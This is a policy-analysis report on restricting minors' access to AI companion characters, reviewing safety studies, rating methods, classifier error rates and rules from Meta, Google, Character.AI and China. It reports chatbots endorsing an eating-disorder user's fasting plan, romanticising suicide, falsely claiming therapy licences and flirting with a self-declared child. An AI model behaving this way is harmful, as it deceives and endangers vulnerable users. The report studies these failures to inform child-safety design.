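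One therapist character also can't represent all therapist characters. For a small study, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked chatbots to support six bad ideas, such as leaving school or dating a teacher. One therapist character on Character.AI endorsed one idea and another endorsed three. Six ideas are too few to rank the two, but characters of the same type may well differ from each other more than the averages for different types do.

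### Harm from neutral characters

A best friend on Character.AI might have a strange definition, and a carefully chosen character might do better. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, deliberately avoided characters such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully", which could have inflated the results, and used two popular characters with neutral names, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend".

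A model played nine vulnerable users, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. Each user first chatted with the companion about family, work and hobbies, then moved on to risky situations. Another model labelled 35.7% of the companion's replies harmful across 1,586 exchanges on Character.AI.

Most of the harm came from agreement. When a user announced a dangerous plan and the character supported or echoed them, the reply was harmful 60.3% of the time. The same pattern appeared on Replika, a companion app built around one partner. When a user with an eating disorder said she wanted to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to support her "in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what". Because the character was being supportive, a reviewer looking for cruel characters would have no reason to remove it.

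Replika's overall rate was 15.2%, less than half of Character.AI's, even though the researchers used the same simulated users and risky situations and also set Replika to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend. This suggests that the service made a large difference to the harm, since the role was roughly the same. The model that labelled the replies agreed with human judgement on only 87% of a sample from Replika, but errors of that size probably don't explain the gap.

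The subject of the conversation made an even larger difference. Playing the same role in both cases, Replika gave no harmful replies in the four situations written for users with anxiety, but 62.5% of its replies were harmful when users with an eating disorder talked about making up for what they had eaten.

These results count against blocking only villains, but less clearly against blocking romantic partners. "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend" are neutral only in the sense that they aren't cruel, and a ban on romantic role-play would remove both. Juneja and Lomidze did not test a teacher or a travelling companion on Character.AI, so we can't tell from their study how much such a ban would help.

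### When the same character changes

A character can also be harmful under one setting and much less so under another, so the choice between "character" and "service" is a little too simple. In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tested four dark Character.AI characters, each with more than 5 million recorded interactions, in two of the service's conversation styles: "Meow", which favours quick wit, and "Roar", which adds more strategic reasoning.

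Simulated patients filled in a depression questionnaire before and after each conversation. Their scores worsened in 33% of Meow-style conversations with Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive, and in all of the Roar-style ones. With a possessive demon, scores worsened in 29% of Meow conversations and 21% of Roar conversations. A reviewer who tested both characters only in the Meow style would have seen little difference between them and might have left Alex available. A reviewer who judged the characters by name would probably have blocked the demon first.

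In Roar, the demon and Alex differed by 79 points, far more than any two types of character did in Wei and colleagues' study. Some characters may therefore be much worse than others, and blocking access to those few could greatly help the people who talk to them.

The evidence for this is thin. Each percentage comes from only 24 conversations, and even a one-point rise on the 27-point questionnaire counted as worsening. Counting only rises of at least five points, the size doctors consider meaningful, lowers Alex's rate to 29% in Roar and zero in Meow. Qiu and colleagues also tested no friendly characters. Signs of delusion worsened in over 90% of conversations overall, so the simulated patients may have tended to get worse whoever they talked to.

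### Different characters do different kinds of harm

The best argument for a gate is that overall rates treat every harm as equal. The three characters in MIRROR-Eval had similar totals, but they harmed people in different ways. This table gives the average number of marks per conversation for four behaviours:

| Behaviour | Best Friend | Bully | Therapist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shaming a user who is thinking about suicide | 0.02 | 4.60 | 0.95 |
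| Making suicide seem peaceful or normal to a user who is planning it | 2.80 | 2.00 | 1.78 |
| Encouraging or assisting the plan | 2.13 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Giving information about methods | 1.30 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Suppose the three characters were equally popular and a service closed the Bully, whose users then split evenly between the other two. Shaming of users with suicidal thoughts would fall by 74%, from 1.86 marks per conversation to 0.49. If the service mainly wants to prevent shaming, closing the Bully works very well, even though the total number of marks in planning conversations would hardly change.

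However, information about methods would rise by 12%, from 0.98 marks to 1.09, because the Best Friend gave the most. It was also the most encouraging. In one conversation, it described the widow's preparations for her death as loving and practical, and in 20 turns it never mentioned a crisis line. Since information about methods can lead to deaths, many people would consider this a bad trade. These results come from single characters, and another friend might behave better, but a service that closes unkind characters should check what the kind ones will tell the users who move to them.

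A kind character may also agree with the user more readily, as Shah and colleagues found in most of the models they tested. A bullying character might argue with the user, but its contempt is also dangerous to someone in a crisis.

Some harms depend much more clearly on the character. In Clark's study, both therapist characters on Character.AI claimed to be licensed when he asked whether they were real therapists, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini, which he had asked to act as therapists, said they were AI. A teenager who believes such a claim may put off seeing a real therapist. A wizard character on the same model has a role that doesn't call for this claim, so blocking characters that pose as professionals could remove most of this harm even if users move to other characters.

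Sexual and romantic roles may be similar. A parent may object to a 13-year-old having an adult boyfriend character even when every line of the conversation is innocent. None of these studies counted that relationship as harm in itself, so by the parent's standard their figures understate what a gate achieves. A service has to decide which relationships it is willing to offer a child, and it can't settle that by running more benchmark questions.

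## Rating characters as mature or suitable

Before a service can keep mature characters from a 13-year-old, it has to decide which characters are mature. It needs a standard for what makes a character unsuitable and evidence about each character. In a catalogue of millions, some ratings will be wrong, so the service also has to decide whether it is worse to block a suitable character or to let a mature one through.

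### What "mature" can mean

Sexual content is the most obvious standard for rating a character, followed by violence. *AICompanionBench* (2026), which tests how well language models judge the safety of companion chatbots, covers both, along with substance abuse, coercion and manipulation. These categories describe what a chatbot does in a conversation. A character who plays a courteous 30-year-old boyfriend and does none of these things would be rated suitable, although many parents would not want their daughter talking to him.

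To exclude him, the service has to judge the relationship that a character offers, such as lover, parent or therapist. Kieserman and colleagues read the definitions of their 1,468 popular Character.AI characters and of 1,000 random ones, and recorded how each set up its relationship with the user:

| What the definition sets up | Popular characters | Random characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
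| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |

Many characters belong in more than one row. A ban on intimate relationships would block most of the popular characters. A stricter rule that allowed only clearly non-intimate characters would leave 5% of them available, because it would also block the 32% whose definitions didn't settle the question. One of these unclear cases was a chatbot representing a group of roommates, whose definition gave little information about them beyond their sexuality.

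The violent character definitions were not especially graphic, so a standard based on gore would let through a boyfriend character who slaps the user and is sorry afterwards.

A character's tendency to encourage dependence is the hardest standard to define. A friend character that remembers an exam and asks how it went may be pleasant company for one teenager but lead another to stop going out. Specialists don't always agree on related behaviour. When Liao and colleagues asked six experts to approve their definitions of harmful behaviours, only four accepted the definition of replacing professional care.

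A service can rate characters on each of these standards separately instead of combining them into one verdict. It can then block romantic characters for all minors, violent ones only for younger children, and clingy ones for any user who seems to be in a crisis, including adults.

### What parents and developmental experts look for

Yu and colleagues' *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* draws on interviews with 26 people, five of them in a pilot. In the main study, eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology read excerpts from real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters, and explained what worried them and why.

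Parents often called a conversation high-risk after a single mention of suicide or one flirtatious line. The experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. If a girl told a character once, after a bad day, that she hated her life, a parent might want to step in immediately, while an expert would want to know whether she had said it before and how much time she spent with the character.

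These two approaches need different tests. Testers can learn from a few hundred short conversations whether a character ever says something alarming, but they need long ones to see whether it gradually becomes the centre of someone's life. A service that runs only short tests has therefore, in effect, adopted the parents' approach.

Twelve participants accepted romance for minors under some conditions, and six rejected it for anyone under 18. To those who accepted it, crushes and flirting seemed fine at 12 or 13 and kissing only for older teenagers, though some would wait until 18. An adult character courting a teenager alarmed participants even when nothing explicit happened.

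It also mattered who initiated the romance. In one conversation the user said they wanted to draw, and the character suddenly took them in its arms. Any service could test for this simply by talking to a character about something ordinary, giving it no encouragement, and seeing whether it turns the conversation towards romance.

The study can't show how common these views are. All the participants lived in the United States, most of the experts qualified through a relevant degree or job, and the researchers interviewed no teenagers. But the disagreements suggest that no single rating will satisfy every family. Participants wanted levels that parents could set for themselves, each with five to ten concrete examples, because a label such as "Level 2" would mean nothing to them.

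### Why film ratings only partly work

Participants also suggested giving characters the ratings that parents know from films and games, such as PG-13 or R. Some wanted a character to have the same rating as the film it came from, which would keep Michael Myers, the killer in the *Halloween* films, away from children with almost no extra work.

Many characters don't come from a film or book whose rating could be applied to them. Kieserman and colleagues found that 39% of popular characters and 57% of random ones came from existing works. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* puts the share at about one in four, a deliberately cautious estimate.

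A suitable source doesn't guarantee a suitable character either. Percy Jackson is the hero of a series of children's books, but in one conversation that Yu and colleagues used, he and the teenage user woke up together in a romantic scene. Participants also noticed a character that claimed to be 14 but talked like an adult grooming a child.

A character's rating is a prediction of how it will behave, because its lines don't exist until a user talks to it, and another user will get different ones. Film raters, by contrast, can watch everything viewers will see. Game raters already have a similar problem, because they can play the game but can't know what strangers will say to each other online. A character's rating can also go out of date without anyone editing the character, because companies replace the underlying models. Liao and colleagues note that companion apps do this without publishing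 version numbers.

Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site, relies on detailed tags and warnings from its writers, and Kieserman and colleagues suggest that Character.AI could try something similar. But a person who writes a character, unlike a fan fiction writer, has to tag it without knowing how the story ends, so the researchers add that services will probably have to check what characters say.

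Yu and colleagues propose "character cards" for families that would list a character's age, values, likely behaviour and limits. A service would first have to find this information, and only 23% of the popular character definitions and 16% of the random ones included an age. Most cards would therefore lack an age unless the service required creators to provide one.

App stores rate the whole app rather than each character, so an algebra tutor and a jealous husband in the same app get the same rating. Of 12 apps listed in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), five general assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, were rated 12+, and seven companion apps were rated 17+.

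### The creator's own label

The easiest evidence to collect is a label from the character's creator. Some services let a creator mark a character as mature, which takes the creator a second and requires no work from the service.

Seven of the 16 services that Wei and colleagues studied did not label characters as mature or suitable. Character.AI and Talkie expected none of their characters to produce adult content, while five others expected all of theirs to. Character.AI let creators choose up to five tags, but these were optional and described what a character was about.

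Where a mature label exists, creators have a reason not to use it, since characters labeled mature reach fewer people. Many creators also can't predict what their characters will do, and some wrote in the greeting that they did not fully control what the character might say. A sensible service would believe a creator who marks a character as mature, but look for other evidence before accepting a creator's claim that a character is suitable.

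### The character definition

Reading the definition takes more work, but software can do most of it. The simplest method is to search for forbidden words. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI used a keyword check to stop creators from entering slurs and profanity, but they still found a character whose text described it as a "pedophile". They reported the character, and it was still there several months later.

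A longer word list would have caught that character, but keyword matching ignores context. One real definition read "Never lets you leave the apartment", which is alarming even though every word is harmless. A list that included "murder" would also block a detective character who solves murders.

A language model can read whole sentences and handle both cases better. Wei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each character's occupation, personality, relationship to the user and other features. In a sample of 1,000 characters, its labels matched the majority label from three models 91% of the time. The researchers checked 100 characters themselves and agreed with its labels on 96.

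Some judgements are difficult even for people. Kieserman and colleagues' coders agreed well overall, but they found unequal power in a relationship harder to identify than obsessive attachment, which often came with telltale words such as "jealous" or "possessive".

One chatbot may also contain several characters. Character.AI designed its form for a single character, but many users put in a family or a whole class. One definition described a husband and his moody teenage sons. A program that looks for a single relationship might find the sons, record "family" and miss the husband. It needs to list everyone in the definition and rate the chatbot by its least suitable character, since the user can talk to any of them.

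A character's definition shows only what its creator wanted, however carefully the service reads it. Kieserman and colleagues leave open whether violent definitions always produce violent characters. Wei and colleagues' averages suggest a connection, but there are exceptions in both directions. When one of Kieserman's team asked a character only "How old are you?", the exchange quickly took on intimate undertones.

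### Test conversations

The service can also test the character by talking to it. Of the three kinds of evidence, only this one includes the model's own behaviour, and it is by far the most expensive to collect.

Liao and colleagues' test used 2,400 replies per chatbot. Testing a million characters this way would produce 2.4 billion replies, which another model would have to judge. Wei and colleagues used much shorter tests, but still needed about a week per service to question 200 characters, partly because they asked one question at a time to avoid overloading the site. A company testing its own characters could run many tests at once.

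Short tests can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a character makes a sexual advance in one conversation out of 50. The chance that none of 20 test conversations includes an advance is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The service would need about 150 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The choice of simulated users also matters, because a service that tests only with cheerful, stable ones may approve a character that would harm a lonely user. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) describes simulated users with high, moderate and low vulnerability, whose psychological state changes during the trial. The moderately vulnerable ones are especially useful for finding subtle lapses, because they approach a boundary without openly asking the chatbot to cross it.

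The judge also has to assess more than tone. In Juneja and Lomidze's test of two Character.AI partners, the most common emotions in the replies were neutral (47%) and caring (15%). A judge checking only for anger or cruelty could miss a calm or caring reply that supports a dangerous plan.

To limit costs, the service can first accept creators' "mature" labels, then have a model read the definitions of the remaining characters. It can run test conversations only with characters that many minors use or whose rating is still unclear.

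### Predicting which characters are less safe

Wei and colleagues tried to predict the results of test conversations from what a service already knows about a character. If this works, the service can test a few thousand characters and estimate the results for the rest.

They gave the program three groups of features. The first was the character's popularity and whether the service allowed it to produce adult content. The second was demographic and covered age, gender, race, appearance and occupation. The third, which they call literary, covered the setting, the character's personality, its relationship to the user, whether it liked the user and whether it had suffered some harm. They turned each possible value into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this character a villain?"

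The program had to sort characters into "safer" and "unsafer". A character counted as unsafer if its rate of unsafe answers was at least one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above the mean, and as safer if its rate was below the mean. The researchers left out the characters in between because they thought either label would be acceptable.

Suppose characters give unsafe answers to 65% of questions on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points. A character at 80% is classed as unsafer, one at 60% is classed as safer, and one at 70% is left out. If the rates follow a bell curve, about a third of all characters are left out.

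The researchers trained six kinds of program on 80% of the remaining characters and tested them on the other 20%. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect program scores 1, and one with 81% precision and 81% recall scores 0.81. These are the best results for some of the categories:

| What the program predicted | Best F1 |
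| --- | --- |
| Unsafe answers overall | 0.81 |
| Security threats | 0.75 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | 0.71 |
| Toxic content | 0.70 |
| Adult content | 0.59 |
| Defamation | 0.56 |

The overall score is good, but a service would probably do worse in practice because it can't leave out the middle third, which contains the hardest cases. The label "safer" is also only relative. The character at 60% in the example gets that label despite failing most of the questions, so a service should not present it to parents as a sign that a character is suitable.

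The score for adult content, 0.59, is poor. In a test with equal numbers of safer and less safe characters, a program that flagged every character would score 0.67. The researchers describe balancing the two groups for training but not for testing, so the right baseline may be lower than 0.67. Even so, a score of 0.59 is too low for deciding which characters a child can open.

Part of the reason may be the small amount of data. Each character answered only about three questions per category on average, so one answer could greatly change its score for adult content, and no program can predict that random variation. A service might get much better results by asking each character 50 questions about sexual content alone. It could also use the private sections of character definitions, which the researchers usually couldn't see.

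The program's features need checking too. Being overweight was one of the useful predictors, and overweight characters were slightly less safe than average. The researchers suggest that creators may combine certain bodies with certain personalities. A service that used this feature would sometimes restrict a harmless character because of its weight, which would be hard to defend to the character's creator. The service could drop the feature and rely on personality and relationship.

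### Mistakes in a catalogue of a million

Suppose a catalogue has 1,000,000 characters, 10% of which are mature. A classifier that catches 80% of the mature characters and wrongly flags 10% of the suitable ones would block 80,000 mature characters and miss 20,000. It would also block 90,000 of the 900,000 suitable characters, so more than half of the characters it blocked would be suitable.

This classifier's F1 is 0.59. It reduces the share of mature characters among those left open from 10% to 2.4%, but a teenager who tries 30 open characters at random still has a 52% chance of meeting at least one mature one.

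The results depend on the standard for "mature", even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Mature characters might make up 2% of the catalogue if only explicitly sexual ones count, or 51%, as in Kieserman and colleagues' random sample, if every intimate relationship counts.

| Share of characters that are mature | Mature ones left open | Suitable ones closed | Share of closed characters that are mature |
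| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 4,000 | 98,000 | 14% |
| 10% | 20,000 | 90,000 | 47% |
| 51% | 102,000 | 49,000 | 89% |

Under a narrow standard for what counts as mature, most of the characters the classifier blocks are suitable. Under a broad one, most of the characters it blocks are mature, but so are nearly a fifth of those it leaves open. A service therefore can't judge a classifier by error rates measured on a different catalogue or with a different standard.

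Staff can correct some of the classifier's mistakes. If they check only the 170,000 characters it flagged, they can reopen up to 90,000 suitable ones, but they will not find the 20,000 mature ones it missed. To estimate how many it missed, they also have to check a random sample of the open characters. In the 10% example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 24 mature ones.

### Reviewing the most popular characters

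Human review is much more practical because users spread their time very unevenly across characters. A typical character in Kieserman and colleagues' popular group had exchanged 28.8 million messages with users, compared with 796 for a typical random one, so reviewing one popular character can matter as much as reviewing about 36,000 ordinary ones.

Suppose the 10,000 most popular of the catalogue's million characters receive 70% of minors' chats. At 15 minutes each, one person could review them in 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of work. Reviewing the whole catalogue would take the same person nearly 150 years.

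The service could use the reviews to correct the classifier. It could also use an allow-list, which closes everything except the characters that reviewers have approved. The table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, that 10% of chats at every level of popularity are with mature characters, and that the classifier makes the same errors everywhere:

| Method | Chats with mature characters that stay open | Chats with suitable characters that close |
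| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Classifier, with staff reviewing the top 10,000 | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Allow-list of approved characters from the top 10,000 | 0% | 27% |

Reviewing 1% of the characters removes 70% of each kind of mistake. The allow-list blocks 99% of the suitable characters but only 30% of the chats with them, because most of the characters it blocks have few users. If reviewers missed one mature character in 20, the first-column figures in the last two rows would rise by 0.35 points.

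The benefit may be larger than this, since popular characters on Character.AI were about twice as likely as randomly chosen ones to involve violence or obsessive attachment. The service should rank characters by how much minors use them, because a character popular with adults may have hardly any young users.

A character's traffic is a poor guide to the danger it poses to one person, though. A lonely boy may spend every evening with a character that nobody else uses. A rule that sent characters to reviewers after 1,000 messages would miss more than half of the catalogue that Kieserman and colleagues collected, where the median was 733 messages. An allow-list would keep those characters blocked, but with a classifier the boy's protection would depend on its initial rating. A service could reduce this risk by also reviewing any character that a single minor spends many hours with.

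### Four difficult characters

One example is a 300-year-old vampire who looks 19 and has fallen in love with the user. A service should rate him mature for minors because, although his sexual content and violence may be acceptable, he courts the child, and lovers were among the less safe character types in Wei and colleagues' study. A rating based on films might allow him, since cinemas show vampire romances to young teenagers, but the vampires in those films court other characters. If his creator made him 16, the age gap would disappear, and Yu and colleagues' more permissive participants might accept him for older teenagers, provided that tests showed he didn't go beyond flirting.

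One creator may write a historical dictator for a history class, to answer questions about how he took power, while another may write him as a "war crazy tyrant" who adores the user. Both characters have the same name, so the service has to read their definitions to tell them apart. It can rate the second one mature immediately. The first needs a test in which a simulated pupil asks why he persecuted people and then begins to sympathise with him. Some of Yu and colleagues' participants feared this slide from curiosity to sympathy. The character could be suitable for older teenagers if he explains his reasons without trying to win the pupil over, but if he starts recruiting, he should be rated mature even if his dates are accurate.

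The service should rate a strict teacher suitable if the character makes children show their working, and mature if it is written for romance. Teachers were among the ten safest occupations in Wei and colleagues' study, and strictness alone is no reason to restrict a character. But one example in Kieserman and colleagues' paper lists "Strict" and "Math Professor" next to "Natural Red lips" and the character's sexuality, and they classed romance between teachers and pupils as taboo. If the definition says only "strict teacher", a short test conversation about homework should show which kind it is, because the romantic version will probably stray from the subject.

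A **devoted best friend** character is kind, never flirts and always has time. His creator would call him suitable, nothing in his definition would worry a reviewer, and friend characters gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than average in Wei and colleagues' study. Yet the Best Friend that Liao and colleagues tested did serious harm in most of its conversations with suicidal users. Only long test conversations can settle the devoted friend's rating. In these, a lonely simulated user should cancel plans with real friends to keep talking and at some point mention wanting to die. To pass, the character has to encourage the user to keep the plans, accept a goodbye without making the user feel guilty, and direct the user to crisis help. Until the service has run that test, it should list him as unrated and keep him closed to users it already knows to be vulnerable.

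## Choosing how much to close

Once a service has rated its characters, it has to decide how many of them a minor should lose. Companies and governments have settled on five main answers, which run from closing some characters to ending open-ended chat for everyone under 18:

| What the service closes to minors | What they can still use | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Characters it has flagged as unsuitable | All other characters | Character.AI, before November 2025 |
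| Every character it has not approved | A short list of characters | Meta in 2025 |
| Certain roles, such as lover or parent | Characters in other roles | Google's Gemini, and China since July 2026 |
| All characters | A general assistant | Meta from early 2026 |
| Open-ended chat | Other features, such as stories | Character.AI since November 2025 |

The order is only rough. A ban on romantic roles allows many wizard and detective characters that a short approved list would exclude. But the ban covers a boyfriend the user invents halfway through a chat, which no list of characters can do.

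Character.AI and Meta each moved from a narrower limit to a wider one. These changes don't show that the narrower limits failed, because a company facing lawsuits or a trial may replace a safeguard that was working.

### Closing the characters a service has flagged

Character.AI combined the narrowest kind of limit with its separate teenage model. In the guidelines that ConductAtlas archived, the company did not say how many characters were in the "narrower set" open to teenagers. The phrase could mean that it left out one character in a thousand or all but a thousand.

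A limit like this takes little away from teenagers. A fourteen-year-old who talks to a dragon or a detective notices no change. Creators can dispute the decision to close a particular character. The limit also suits a huge catalogue, since the service has to act only on the characters it objects to.

The drawback is that a character stays open until someone flags it. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a Character.AI chatbot called "Bestie Epstein", modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, that had already had more than 3,000 conversations. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the chatbot kept flirting with an adult journalist after she told it she was a child. The company later took it down. A year earlier, the BBC had found Character.AI chatbots that impersonated two dead British teenagers.

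Suppose users publish 10,000 characters a day, a tenth of them mature, and the service takes three days on average to flag a mature one. Even if it eventually flags them all, about 3,000 mature characters (10,000 × 0.1 × 3) are open to minors at any moment. The service could avoid this by hiding each new character from minors, but not from adults, until it has a rating.

Character.AI's later decision to end teenagers' chats is weak evidence about whether the narrower set of characters worked. The 14-year-old boy whose mother sued the company died before it announced the teenage model, so his case is not a test of that model. The company also used the narrower set and the model together, so even a clear fall in harmful chats would not have shown which of them caused it.

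### Opening only approved characters

Meta lets people create characters and chat with them in its apps. In 2025 Reuters obtained internal documents suggesting that the company's guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Nolan reports that a Meta spokesperson told Fortune the examples were inaccurate and the company had removed them. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta then promised to keep its chatbots out of sexual role-play with minors.

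By October 2025 the company had also closed most of its characters to teenagers. Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that teenagers could reach only "a limited group of AI characters" on topics such as education, sports and hobbies, but not romance.

On an allow-list like this, every character stays closed until someone at the company approves it, including new characters, mislabelled ones and those whose rating is uncertain. A short list also makes thorough testing practical. At 150 test conversations per character, as in the earlier example, 100 characters need 15,000 conversations, while a catalogue of a million needs 150 million.

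But Meta described its list by subject, and a character can keep to a safe subject and still have an unsafe relationship with a user. Suppose a girl talks every night to an approved running-coach character. It discusses only training, but it keeps telling her that no one else takes her running seriously. To catch this, Meta would have to test how its approved characters treat a user who is becoming attached.

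Besides using the list, Meta designed the characters to avoid inappropriate conversations about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and aimed for answers that would fit in a film suitable for ages 13 and over. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the company added a note that the association neither rates nor endorses this content.

Mosseri and Wang also announced controls that would let parents block individual characters or turn off one-on-one character chats entirely. Ortutay (2025) reports in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* that parents would see the topics their children discussed, but not the full conversations. A father might learn that his daughter talks about running, but not what the coach character tells her. Blocking individual characters is manageable when the company has approved a few dozen, but no parent can work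 through millions.

Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thought Meta's announcements that week were meant to prevent legislation and reassure parents. He may be right, but an approved list can protect children whatever the company's motive. Meta withdrew the approved characters a few months later, so there was little time to learn whether the list protected children.

### Forbidding a role, whoever plays it

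A rule about roles also applies to characters that no reviewer has seen. For example, Google's "persona protections" for younger users bar its AI models from explicitly claiming to be sentient, simulating romantic relationships, flirting, or playing harmful characters, real or fictional.

A character can claim to be sentient in a single sentence, so a check on each reply might catch it. Romance can be harder to recognise. "I saved you a seat" is an ordinary line from a classmate, but it may be part of a courtship if the last twenty messages were about a first date. The model or a classifier needs the earlier conversation to tell the difference.

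Google does not define in its post what makes a character harmful, so the scope of the ban on harmful characters is unclear. A strict reading would stop a pupil who is studying *Macbeth* from asking Macbeth why he killed the king, while a loose one might let the model play a present-day extremist recruiting teenagers. A company could solve this by allowing villains who explain themselves in a lesson and forbidding those who try to win the user over.

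Role rules come closest to meeting parents' objections to a character that plays an adult boyfriend, and they can leave most uses of a general assistant unaffected. On a companion service, the same rules can be drastic, because most of the popular characters that Kieserman and colleagues studied set up an intimate relationship.

Google also runs classifiers on what users type and what the model writes. If the model accepts a role it should have refused, a classifier may still block the worst replies, but it could let through a romance with no explicit content.

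Some American states restrict a professional role in a similar way, for adults as well as children. California's AB 489, passed in 2025, bars AI products from implying that they hold a health-care licence. Illinois went further the same year and prohibited AI from providing therapy, though licensed professionals may use it for supporting tasks. The therapist characters in Clark's study that claimed to be licensed would conflict with the California law. A character that admitted to being AI might comply with that law but could still conflict with the Illinois one by acting as a therapist.

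### China's ban on virtual partners and relatives

China has a national role ban for minors. Five government bodies, led by the internet regulator, published measures on "human-like interaction services" on April 10, 2026, which took effect on July 15. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the international law firm Latham & Watkins, the measures prohibit services from offering any minor a virtual intimate relationship, such as a virtual partner or family member.

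The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and manner to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude services that don't provide such interaction, such as customer service, work assistants and education. A maths app with a cartoon owl that explains fractions probably wouldn't be covered. If a companion app had the same owl ask a girl about her day every evening, the measures would apply, and the app would need her parents' consent if she was under 14. If the owl played the role of her adoptive mother, the ban would apply even with their consent.

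Google's rules single out romance, but the Chinese ban would also stop companion apps from offering minors virtual relatives, such as a grandmother. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports that some users had recreated dead relatives with customised voices and personalities. It also cites the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who argues that emotional investment in these services can make people dependent on them and less able to resolve conflicts or form deep relationships. That concern applies to virtual parents at least as much as to virtual boyfriends.

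Latham & Watkins do not include a best friend in their examples of forbidden relationships. However, the measures also forbid services from catering excessively to users, encouraging dependence or damaging users' real relationships. A service could therefore lawfully offer a friend character that still breaks the rules by how it behaves. That seems sensible, given how badly Character.AI's Best Friend did in Liao and colleagues' tests, but it leaves the service to decide when attention has become excessive.

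The government encourages companies to expand into "child-oriented care", according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), so it does not want to keep these products away from children altogether. Companies that build products for this kind of care will have to work out when an attentive AI carer becomes a virtual parent.

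The role ban is one of several requirements. Services must identify minors and put them in a separate mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. They must also let parents receive safety alerts, see summaries of their child's use, limit spending and block particular characters. If a user of any age appears to be in mortal danger, the service must step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

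The fines are small for a large technology company, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. The authorities can also make a company stop offering the service, which is a much stronger threat. App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before they list it.

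On the day the measures took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features of their general chatbots, Doubao and Qianwen. Alibaba closed its feature immediately, while ByteDance gave users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, another of its apps. The operators of several other chatbots reported an influx of users from the two services and began to require identity checks.

The timing suggests that a ban meant for minors may have led ByteDance and Alibaba to take companions away from adults too, but there were other pressures. Tencent had removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao two weeks earlier, and Sixth Tone attributes the industry's earlier restrictions mainly to suggestive content. In 2023 the developer MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores over pornographic content, and its product manager said 80% of users had suggestive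 or explicit conversations there.

ByteDance also kept a companion product, so the change separated companions from its main assistant instead of ending them. That makes it easier to limit age checks to the companion product, so a student who only wants help with an essay doesn't have to prove her age. The reports don't show how many minors moved with the other users or whether they could still find a virtual partner afterwards.

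### Removing every character but keeping the assistant

On January 23, 2026, Meta announced in an update to Mosseri and Wang's post that teenagers everywhere would lose access to all its AI characters over the following weeks, until a new version was ready. The pause covered users who had given a teenager's birthday and those whom Meta's age-prediction system suspected of being teenagers. These users could still use the company's general assistant, and adults kept access to the characters.

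Meta said it was already developing new characters for adults and teenagers. According to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*, a spokesperson told The Verge that the company did not want to build the parental controls twice. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, notes that the pause came days before a New Mexico trial over claims that Meta's platform had put children at risk of sexual exploitation. Either reason could explain the pause even if the approved characters had behaved well.

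If a company removes every character, nobody has to rate them, and a mislabelled one can't slip through. The company can test a replacement before offering it to teenagers, and students keep a tool that can explain photosynthesis or check an essay. Removing them all is a sensible temporary measure for a company that has just discovered a serious fault in its characters.

But if the company removes the menu of characters without also forbidding the role, a teenager can still ask the assistant to play the vampire. Even an assistant that refuses the role can give dangerous advice without playing a character. Common Sense Media found that Meta AI's safety systems failed vulnerable teenagers in every mode, including when they messaged the chatbot directly.

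Whether the assistant is safer depends on the company. Judging by Liao and colleagues' crisis conversations, moving a distressed teenager from Character.AI's Best Friend to Claude would probably help a great deal, while moving her to Grok might barely help.

OpenAI's history shows that an assistant with no catalogue of characters to close needs ways to recognise teenagers and restrict what it does with them. The company was introducing new age checks in January 2026, according to Oreskovic. *ChatGPT's Stricter Teen Mode Starts Rolling Out Today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the stricter mode began on August 18. The mode bans romantic role-play, which limits the roles that an otherwise open assistant can take on.

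Meta planned to limit its new characters for teenagers to topics such as sports and education, but gave no date for them. As of July 2026, its post had still not announced the characters' return, and it is unclear whether teenagers had them back by December. Meta's next steps applied to conversations with its AI more generally. In July it announced alerts for parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Hutchinson reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) that in October Meta let parents see the topics their children raised in the app, but still not the conversations.

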